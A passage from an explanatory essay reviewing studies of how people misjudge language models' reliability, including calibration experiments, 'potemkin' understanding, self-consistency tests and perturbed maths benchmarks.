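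This reversal is good evidence that a more capable model's errors are no easier to foresee, but not that cautious people would be better off with Alpaca. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The two scores therefore mean that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it then failed. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model fails. GPT-4 fails far fewer, so a cautious user might still see fewer mistakes from it.

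Some of the errors would have been hard for anyone to foresee. Llama-2, another of the eight models, correctly tracked which football player ended up in which position after a series of swaps, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong.

### What is hard for people

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which people guessed how an agent would do on one task from how it did on another. The paper reports that they guessed well when the agent was a person and poorly when it was a language model.

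In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people misjudge models because they assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Among humans, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. A student who fails at long division is unlikely to manage calculus, and one who manages calculus can almost certainly divide. People who reason the same way about a model can give it too much credit after an impressive success and too little after a silly mistake.

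The two economists tested this with 414 problems from an international school maths test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and the average person got 67%. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard than on the others. Participants still expected it to do worse on them, though the drop they expected was about half as large as the one they expected for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

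Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. In the final round, which had ten problems of each kind, this policy would get about 14 of the 20 right on average, compared with 13 for using only the AI and 10 for using only humans.

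When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The groups were small, with fewer than 60 people each, and participants lost little by using the AI for everything. Even so, the experiment suggests that a humanlike presentation makes it harder to notice that a model's strengths differ from a person's.

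*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found the same tendency before most people had much experience with chatbots. Participants overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own, and expected an agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Long and confident answers

People judge a model's answer by how it reads as well as by what the model has got right before. They often don't see other useful evidence of its reliability. For example, when a model chooses between four options, it assigns each a probability. The probability of the chosen option is a measure of the model's confidence and can help indicate whether the answer is right, but the reader usually sees only the explanation.

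Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Across two experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

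One thing the researchers measured was calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

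Suppose a user reads 20 answers. She is 90% sure of each of the first ten, and six of those are right, which is a gap of 0.3. She is 60% sure of each of the other ten, and six of those are right, so there is no gap. Her calibration error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. The measure ignores direction, so her error would be the same if she had been 60% sure of the first ten and nine of them had been right.

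If she had said 60% for all 20 answers, her calibration error would have been zero, but she would have had no idea which answers to believe. So the researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

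There was a gap on both measures. With GPT-3.5, participants' calibration error was about 0.29, so their confidence was typically off by 29 percentage points. Those who thought they knew the topic did no better than the rest. For all three models, the model's own confidence was much better calibrated than the participants' confidence in it. The gap in discrimination was also large:

| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by participants |
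|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Most of the participants' calibration error on the multiple-choice questions was overconfidence, probably partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They spread the questions fairly evenly between those where the model was unsure and those where it was confident, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%. A participant who had found ChatGPT reliable in everyday use would look overconfident on such a hard set. This does not explain the poor discrimination, because a general belief that the model is usually right does not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

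A second experiment varied the explanations, which began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the barest version only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were, sensibly, less confident when the explanation expressed doubt. But they were also more confident after longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest version.

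The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalysed the existing responses, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed considerably in that selection.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. Outside the laboratory, a reader who learns that a model is unsure can look the answer up or ask an expert. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being informative, since a model that was confidently wrong would mislead readers more effectively.

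Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model might write as though it were certain even when it has useful information about its reliability. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour a convincing manner. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words may be ones that support it.

The models in these two studies are now out of date, and so are the figures for their accuracy. The findings about readers are likely to last longer, since a long explanation can impress people whichever model wrote it. A later experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, gives this some support. In August 2025, 604 people were given difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model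 called Theta. Participants agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be chance. They did notice when Theta contradicted itself, for instance by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned, and agreed with 62% of its contradictory answers compared with 85% of its consistent ones. However, GPT-4o wrote the answers, so this experiment didn't test current models either.

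### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether descriptions of models change what people think models are. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, they showed some participants one of three videos, each up to five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The rest saw no video. The videos followed Dennett's three ways of explaining a chess computer: by its physics, its design or its apparent aims. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

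The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76. Ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, averaged 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Ratings for emotional capacities were also higher, at 2.15 compared with 1.62, but still close to the bottom of the scale. Whichever video they had seen, hardly anyone thought that models had bodily capacities, such as getting tired. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

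The experiment shows that a short video can change people's beliefs, but it does not show which group was closer to the truth, because there is no agreed answer to how far a language model "knows things". The effect appeared again in the 2025 experiment, although ratings for cognitive capacities had fallen overall in the nine months between the two experiments.

The videos had much less effect on behaviour. In the 2025 experiment, people agreed with about 75% of Theta's answers whichever video they had seen, except that those who had watched the machine video agreed with fewer of the contradictory answers (57%). In the first experiment, people who had seen the *tool* video said they trusted models' outputs more than those who had seen the companion video did. People can evidently see more of a mind in a model without relying more on what it says.

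In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported on a survey of 300 people in the United States. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds of them thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and those who used it more were more likely to think so. Using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who readily see minds in things may enjoy using it more.

The two-thirds figure includes everyone who gave a rating above the bottom of a scale from 1 to 100. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 people in 2024. They found that 57% gave a rating above the minimum, but the median was 6. It is more accurate to say that most people did not rule consciousness out than that they believed in it. Unlike in the earlier study, people who used ChatGPT and similar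 chatbots more often did not give ChatGPT higher ratings, although people who used companion apps such as Replika more often did.

The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The choices actually came from earlier participants, so they were no more accurate than people's own. People switched 58% of the time when the advice disagreed with them. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, meaning capacities such as memory and reasoning, switched more often, but those who credited it with more experience, such as happiness or fear, switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile or biased.

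People may also judge whether a chatbot is conscious and whether it is competent by different signs. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's talk seemed conscious to people mainly when it reflected on itself or expressed emotion, and less because it seemed knowledgeable. The same sign made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. So the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to read a mind into a conversation, may not predict well how far they will rely on a chatbot for facts. How intelligent they think it is seems to matter more, at least for factual questions.

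### Too little credit

People can also decide that a model understands less than it does. Lin lists six common misconceptions about language models, several of which point this way:

| Misconception | Which way it errs | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Too little | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token |
| They produce the average of the internet | Too little | Training fits common patterns in text |
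| They only repeat their training data | Too little | They do reproduce some passages word for word |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Either | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store conversations |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Neither | Some products do add separate filters |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | Either | They do many tasks well without a humanlike mind |

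Each of these takes something true and applies it too widely. The second, for example, treats bland writing as inevitable, but Lin argues that it usually comes from how a company sets up its product, including settings that favour the most likely words, and that different settings and instructions can produce much less predictable text.

Some of these ideas appear in official rules. As of April 2026, the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science said that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative and critical thinking as something a system either has or lacks, when a journal needs to know how reliably a given system does a given task. The sentence may be true if it means that models don't think *as humans do*, but an editor can't use it to judge whether a model can find a flaw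 in a paper's statistics. If it means that models can't do such work well, it needs to be tested. On one benchmark of questions about scientific papers, a model with search tools reached 85% precision, compared with 74% for human experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

The publishers could give better reasons for restricting AI. For example, a model can't take responsibility for a paper as an author can, however good its critical thinking. It is also unclear how much harm the sentence does. Lin's article has no data on how many editors believe it or turn down useful help because of it. The article does cite a study in which AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

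Better evidence that people undervalue models comes from medicine. In a randomised trial from 2024 that Lin describes, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors who could use it may have dismissed good suggestions or not known how to ask for them. In a later trial with the same cases, doctor and AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Doctors who worked this way were between 82% and 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

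Dreyfuss and Raux measured dismissal more directly, with an AI chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and bringing up children. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but it sometimes misreads a question. The researchers showed about 900 current or expectant parents some of its real failures. All the answers were equally useless, but half the parents saw mistakes that a person might have made and the other half saw stranger ones. In the paper's example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install it would be a mistake of the first kind, and advice on the best brand of baby food would be one of the second.

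Parents lowered their estimate of how well the chatbot Dewey performs by 80% more after strange failures than after plausible ones. When they could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen plausible ones. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. An answer about baby food would be a sign of serious confusion in a person, but it was a poor guide to how Dewey handles most questions.

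This study measures dismissal carefully and ends with a real choice. Earlier work in psychology also examined "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. But most of the studies described here are better suited to finding excess credit. Steyvers and colleagues used questions that the models often got wrong, and the high-stakes score in Vafa's study gives almost all its weight to misplaced trust. Even so, the Steyvers data show slight signs of underattribution. On the multiple-choice questions, participants rejected the model's answer 18% of the time. When they did, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time.

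Too much credit is also easier to notice in ordinary life than too little. A person who trusts a wrong answer may discover the mistake when the sum doesn't add up or the cited article doesn't exist. A parent who gives up on Dewey after the answer about baby food never sees the good answers it would have given her. To measure that loss, researchers would have to give people a model known to be reliable on a task they care about, let them ignore it, and count the right answers they turned down.

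## Which tests reveal that correct answers lack understanding?

An exam covers only a small part of its subject, but teachers know the mistakes students tend to make, so they can write one that students who lack understanding will usually fail. Models may make different mistakes, so a model could pass the exam despite a misunderstanding that no student has ever had. Researchers look for such misunderstandings by asking a model to use an idea it has explained, judge its own answers, or solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form.

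### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out when an exam made for people is also valid for a model. They start with every piece of text relevant to a concept. For a haiku, this includes possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept labels each piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct, and each of the others is a way of misunderstanding the concept.

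There are a huge number of possible misunderstandings, but people have only a few of them. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that catch every mistake people really make. The paper calls the smallest such group of questions a keystone set. If H is the set of interpretations that people have, and f* is the correct one, then S is a keystone set when

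if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f*

and no question in S can be left out.

Suppose the only mistake people make about prime numbers is to think "prime" means "odd", and an examiner has three questions to choose from.

| | a: Is 2 prime? | b: Is 7 prime? | c: Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The human misconception | 0 | 1 | 1 |
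| A model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A pupil who says that 2 is prime cannot have the misconception, so question a is a keystone by itself. Question c would work equally well. An examiner has no reason to ask pupils question b, whether 7 is prime, because they get it right with or without the misconception. But the model answers a correctly, would also answer c correctly, and gets b wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call a question like b a potemkin, after the fake villages that were only façades.

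The tutor who asked Maya whether 0.45 is larger than 0.3 made a simpler mistake. That question was not a keystone even for people, because Maya could answer it correctly using her rule that longer decimals are larger.

An exam built from keystones is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. The paper states a stronger condition than necessary, that models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A single potemkin shows that a keystone has failed. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample drawn the same way, but its score no longer justifies trusting it with everything else that someone who understood the concept could do.

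The framework doesn't allow for slips. Its formal definition implies that a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line has the wrong interpretation of haikus. To tell misunderstandings from slips, researchers need to ask many questions and have some idea of how often a person who understands would get them wrong.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku normally understands what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

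They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it. In classification, a model decided whether an example fitted the concept. Some of the literary examples came from recent poetry competitions, so they would not be in the models' training data. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled Reddit posts for signs of bias. In generation, a model produced its own example under extra conditions, such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

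GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first and third lines rhyme. But when it had to finish the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it supplied "soft". When the researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said they do not. Another model defined a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and offered "glow" and "leather" as an example.

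| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers a model gives when it uses concepts it has defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this rate for classification, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong and doubling makes a rate of 1 mean "no better than guessing". They did not double the rates for the other two tasks, because guessing would hardly ever produce a correct answer such as a valid sonnet.

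Only the classification rate is doubled, though some readers have assumed that all three are, which would put the error rates for generation and editing at only 20%. The paper's captions mention doubling only for classification, and its detailed results confirm this. For example, GPT-4o had one attempt at generating an example of each of nine game theory concepts, and its reported failure rate is 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. If that rate were doubled, GPT-4o would have failed three and a half times, which is impossible.

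The main table in the conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which must be a misprint. All seven models in that table have rates of at least 0.47, and their average is 0.55, which is also the overall rate given in the detailed table at the back.

The averages don't show how much error rates differ between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists' labels on 31% of classifications. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to construct one. A model can seem to understand the same set of concepts very well or poorly, depending on the task.

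### Would people do better?

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks are not too hard by showing mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. "Glow" and "leather" is a convincing example. But the researchers picked these examples to support their argument, so we cannot tell from them how many of the other mistakes are equally strange.

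Some of the tasks would be hard for people too. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Models had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, of which a stated number were Pareto optimal, sometimes without using any number twice. A good economics student could understand the idea and still get this wrong. The Reddit posts raise a different problem, because the researchers used the majority view of three psychologists as the correct answer, and a model could lose marks for agreeing with the third. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about why his girlfriend is so secretive about her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own.

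People also memorise definitions. The student in the Internet Encyclopedia's example, who memorises textbook facts, could probably define Pareto optimality and then fail to recognise a case of it. If there are many such students, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is failing in the same way they do.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried larger keystones. They required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, then tested the model on ten more questions about the concept. Models got all ten right 19% of the time after giving only a correct definition, and 40% of the time after also getting four classifications right. The researchers call the gain modest, but ten correct answers out of ten is a demanding standard. If a model's errors were independent,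 it could reach 19% by getting about 85% of single questions right, and 40% by getting about 91% right.

The obvious next step is to ask a few hundred people to define the same concepts, then give those who succeed the same three tasks. If they disagreed with the psychologists on a quarter of the posts, the models' results would look ordinary. If they hardly ever failed, there would be good reason to think the models had misunderstood in an unfamiliar way. Without that comparison, the study is strong evidence that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but much weaker evidence that their mistakes were unlike people's.

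*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives another reason to distrust definitions. It tested whether models could tell correct definitions of software terms from falsified ones. The models could notice when a term appeared in the wrong context but were unreliable when the context was right and the definition was wrong in some other way. They also rejected some correct definitions. The paper concludes that models know a great deal about the terms but have only a superficial grasp of how the terms relate. If so, a model could write a good definition without being able to tell it from a slightly wrong one.

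The gap between knowing something and using it also varies widely from model to model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character in a story believes with how well they use that belief to answer further questions. A Llama model recognised 99.4% of mental states but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another set of stories the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and in one comparison a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. Changing how the models were run closed part of the gap, so some failures did not come from a lack of ability.

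### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a pupil who thinks "prime" means "odd", or it may apply the concept differently from one answer to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one fitted the concept. A model with a consistent misconception would classify them the same way both times, so a mismatch suggests incoherence. The test takes little work to run because it needs no answer key, but it cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong.

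The team also tried an automated way to estimate how common potemkins are. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, it had to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions, and the researchers counted every grade that differed from the expected grade.

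In the paper's example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a new question, in which one person's father and another person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

The scores for both tests are doubled, so this table gives the plain share of disagreements first, rounded, and the published score in brackets.

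| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Gave an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% (0.64) | 23% (0.46) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% (0.61) | 18% (0.36) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% (0.13) | 19% (0.38) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% (0.09) | 43% (0.86) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% (0.04) | 25% (0.50) |
| o3-mini | 2% (0.03) | 33% (0.66) |
| All nine models | 11% (0.22) | 31% (0.62) |

Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more consistent about their own examples. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini almost never contradicted themselves, while GPT-4o did so about a third of the time. The conference version gives an even lower figure for o3-mini, 0.02. But R1 was no better than DeepSeek-V3 overall at using the concepts. It did slightly better at classification, about the same at generation and clearly worse at editing.

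Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that an unexpected grade always reveals a mistake. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and a model that understood the concept would have got both right. The true rate could be higher, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The 0.62 is a doubled figure, so even if the argument works, the bound on the share of cases with a mistake is 31%. Not every mistake is a misunderstanding, either. The grading instructions required completely correct reasoning, so the model might reject a good answer over a small slip in the working. The wrong answers had to contain a subtle error, which an expert can overlook. If the model failed to introduce an error and then correctly approved the answer, that would also count against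 it. A model that approved everything would score 1, the same as guessing, even if all its original answers were right.

The starting point is also weak, because a potemkin is supposed to be a mistake made after passing a keystone. Nobody has shown that one multiple-choice question is a keystone for anything, and people can guess the answer. The 31% is best read as the rate at which these models made a mistake somewhere in a chain of writing, answering, altering and grading.

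All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published potemkin rates for models released in 2026. The closest thing to an update is by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, who tested whether ten models agree with themselves. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the questions involved 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. Some of the 12 tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the researchers corrected for chance:

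adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If a model agrees with itself 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where chance agreement is 50%, its adjusted agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On such questions, adjusted agreement equals 1 minus the doubled score from the earlier paper.

In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, but both results are uncertain enough that the models may have done no better than chance. Some of these failures could be errors in the rewriting, because if the new question still had a correct option among the old ones, the model was right to choose it.

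In the tests most like the earlier one, models had to give an example or a non-example of a concept. The ten models averaged 0.89 on examples and 0.67 on non-examples, which together correspond to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as the average in 2025. This suggests that newer models still contradicted themselves. It does not mean that models had stopped improving, because the concepts were different and came partly from professional fields.

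How much a model contradicts itself also depends on whether it can reason before answering. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models can list the acceptable answers to a question as well as they can judge answers one at a time. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus judged answers very well but left acceptable ones off their lists. Reasoning closed the gap on questions whose answers the model could find by following a rule. A test that forces a model to answer at once may therefore find contradictions that would not appear in ordinary use.

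### Changing the surface of a problem

A model may get a problem right because its training data included that problem or a very similar one. Researchers can check this by changing details that should not matter. If the model was relying on the original wording, its accuracy should fall. Pfungst did something similar when he changed who knew the answer but kept the sum the same.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition based on mathematical olympiad problems, lists several kinds of change. The examples below apply these, along with a change of numbers, to an invented problem: "A baker packs 4 boxes of 6 rolls and sells 5 rolls. How many are left?"

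| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | After selling 5 rolls from 4 boxes of 6, how many does a baker still have? | 19 |
| New subject | A librarian fills 4 shelves with 6 books each and lends out 5 books. How many are left? | 19 |
| New numbers | A baker packs 7 boxes of 8 rolls and sells 9 rolls. How many are left? | 47 |
| Distraction | The original, with the added sentence "Three of the rolls are slightly burnt." | 19 |
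| Missing fact | A baker packs 4 boxes of rolls and sells 5 rolls. How many are left? | Impossible to tell |

Changing the numbers in a test problem requires a new answer key. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by generating new versions of a problem that keep the original answer.

These changes rule out different explanations for correct answers. A model that has memorised the original text may fail when the rolls become books. A model that has learned a recipe, such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", will pass with any subject and any numbers. To detect this, the tester has to add an irrelevant number or remove a necessary one.

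The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, which they saw as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of those models and found that the evidence was much weaker than it had seemed. Each model's score on the original problems rests on only 100 answers. For a model that gets 80% right, a score based on 100 separate problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a small drop could easily be luck. The 50 versions of a problem also tend to be hard or easy together, so 5,000 altered problems provide much less information than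 5,000 unrelated ones would. The researchers allowed for this by giving every problem its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a right answer = starting level for that problem + effect of altering it

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, so the effect is probably real for some models but far from universal.

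The researchers also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. They measured how demanding the numbers in a problem are by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n, summed over the whole numbers written as digits in the problem

The value of γ is about 2.1 for the baker's 4, 6 and 5, and about 5.1 for 40, 60 and 50. When the researchers accounted for γ, the effect of altering the problem was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those models may have known what to calculate but made arithmetic mistakes.

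The researchers then tried to diagnose particular models' errors by changing the worked examples given with each problem. A small model called phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on altered problems when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. The model gemma-2b recovered when the examples listed the known quantities before solving anything, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. For all but two of the models, the researchers found a better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training. The accuracy score alone did not distinguish between these problems, only some of which have much to do with understanding.

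This is a good correction to a claim about all language models, but it does not rule out the weakness in the models it tested. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original problems are too few to detect small drops. All 20 models are old and fairly small. Długosz and colleagues also did not repeat the most striking part of the original study, in which adding a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

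*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems with seven kinds of change, each in several strengths. The stronger models largely coped with new formats and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini failed badly when the problem came with distracting context. The large drops in earlier studies therefore seem to be due to the models of the time. Harder problems can still expose weaknesses. The organisers of the AIMO challenge report that frontier models lost accuracy on some altered olympiad problems, but they present these as examples of what their method can find, so the report doesn't show how common such failures are.

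### Does the test measure what it names?

A test meant to measure reasoning may measure something else. Psychologists faced this problem when they began testing for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models and lists several things to check, including whether a test covers all the important parts of an ability and whether its scores predict how well a model will do in real use.

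Researchers can also compare tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this with two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the maths scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

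Clever Hans shows why both checks matter. He did well at addition and at reading numbers off cards, so those two tests of arithmetic would have seemed to confirm each other. But he did just as well at spelling and dates, which should have made people wonder whether any of the tests measured arithmetic.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which does not reject the idea that models handle meaning, tested models on tasks in invented languages. The models struggled with these tasks even though they had done very well on established tests of reasoning and language. One had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible way to continue a description, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where it works out what a pronoun refers to. The paper argues that at least some of these benchmarks probably don't require the abilities they are meant to measure.

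That is plausible, but a low score on a new test doesn't by itself show that an old one is invalid. The invented languages may just be harder. A person can understand English pronouns and still struggle with the grammar of a language she has just started learning. The argument would be stronger if people who do well on HellaSwag also did well on the invented languages, because a good score on one would then predict a good score on the other for people but not for models.

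The tests for potemkins need the same checks. If contradicting its own examples and giving unexpected grades both show that a model misunderstands concepts, models that do more of one should do more of the other. The 2025 results don't show this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted their own examples most but were among the three best at grading, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely contradicted its examples and was the worst at grading. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to conclude that the true relationship is negative, but these results give no sign that the two tests measure the same thing.

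Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether self-consistency, or how consistently a model applies its concepts, predicts anything that matters in practice. They used a collection of realistic medical cases in which models had made mistakes that doctors confirmed, and counted how often each of their ten models repeated those mistakes. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers allowed for each model's performance on ordinary medical exam questions. They estimate that a 0.1 increase in a model's adjusted agreement goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

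The result comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it, so there is no reason to think that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. Much of the relationship also came from one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges its own work. In the medical cases, models often gave broadly correct advice but left out a warning sign or a next step. It is not very surprising that a model that approves of incomplete reasoning also gives incomplete advice. But a hospital that asked such a model to check its own advice would get little protection, because the model would tend to approve its own omissions.

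## Do a model's explanations and internal workings show what it understands?

People usually assume that anyone who can explain why something works understands it. A plumber says a radiator is cold because it has air in it. She opens a valve to let the air out, and the radiator warms up. Her explanation is correct, and it is also why she opened the valve. A language model can give an equally good explanation that had no influence on what it did. Researchers have therefore begun to check models' explanations against results and against the computations that produced the answers.

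### Right actions, wrong reasons

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether a model that acts well also explains well. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 two kinds of engineering problem, using GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the trouble, chose a change from a fixed list and received the result.

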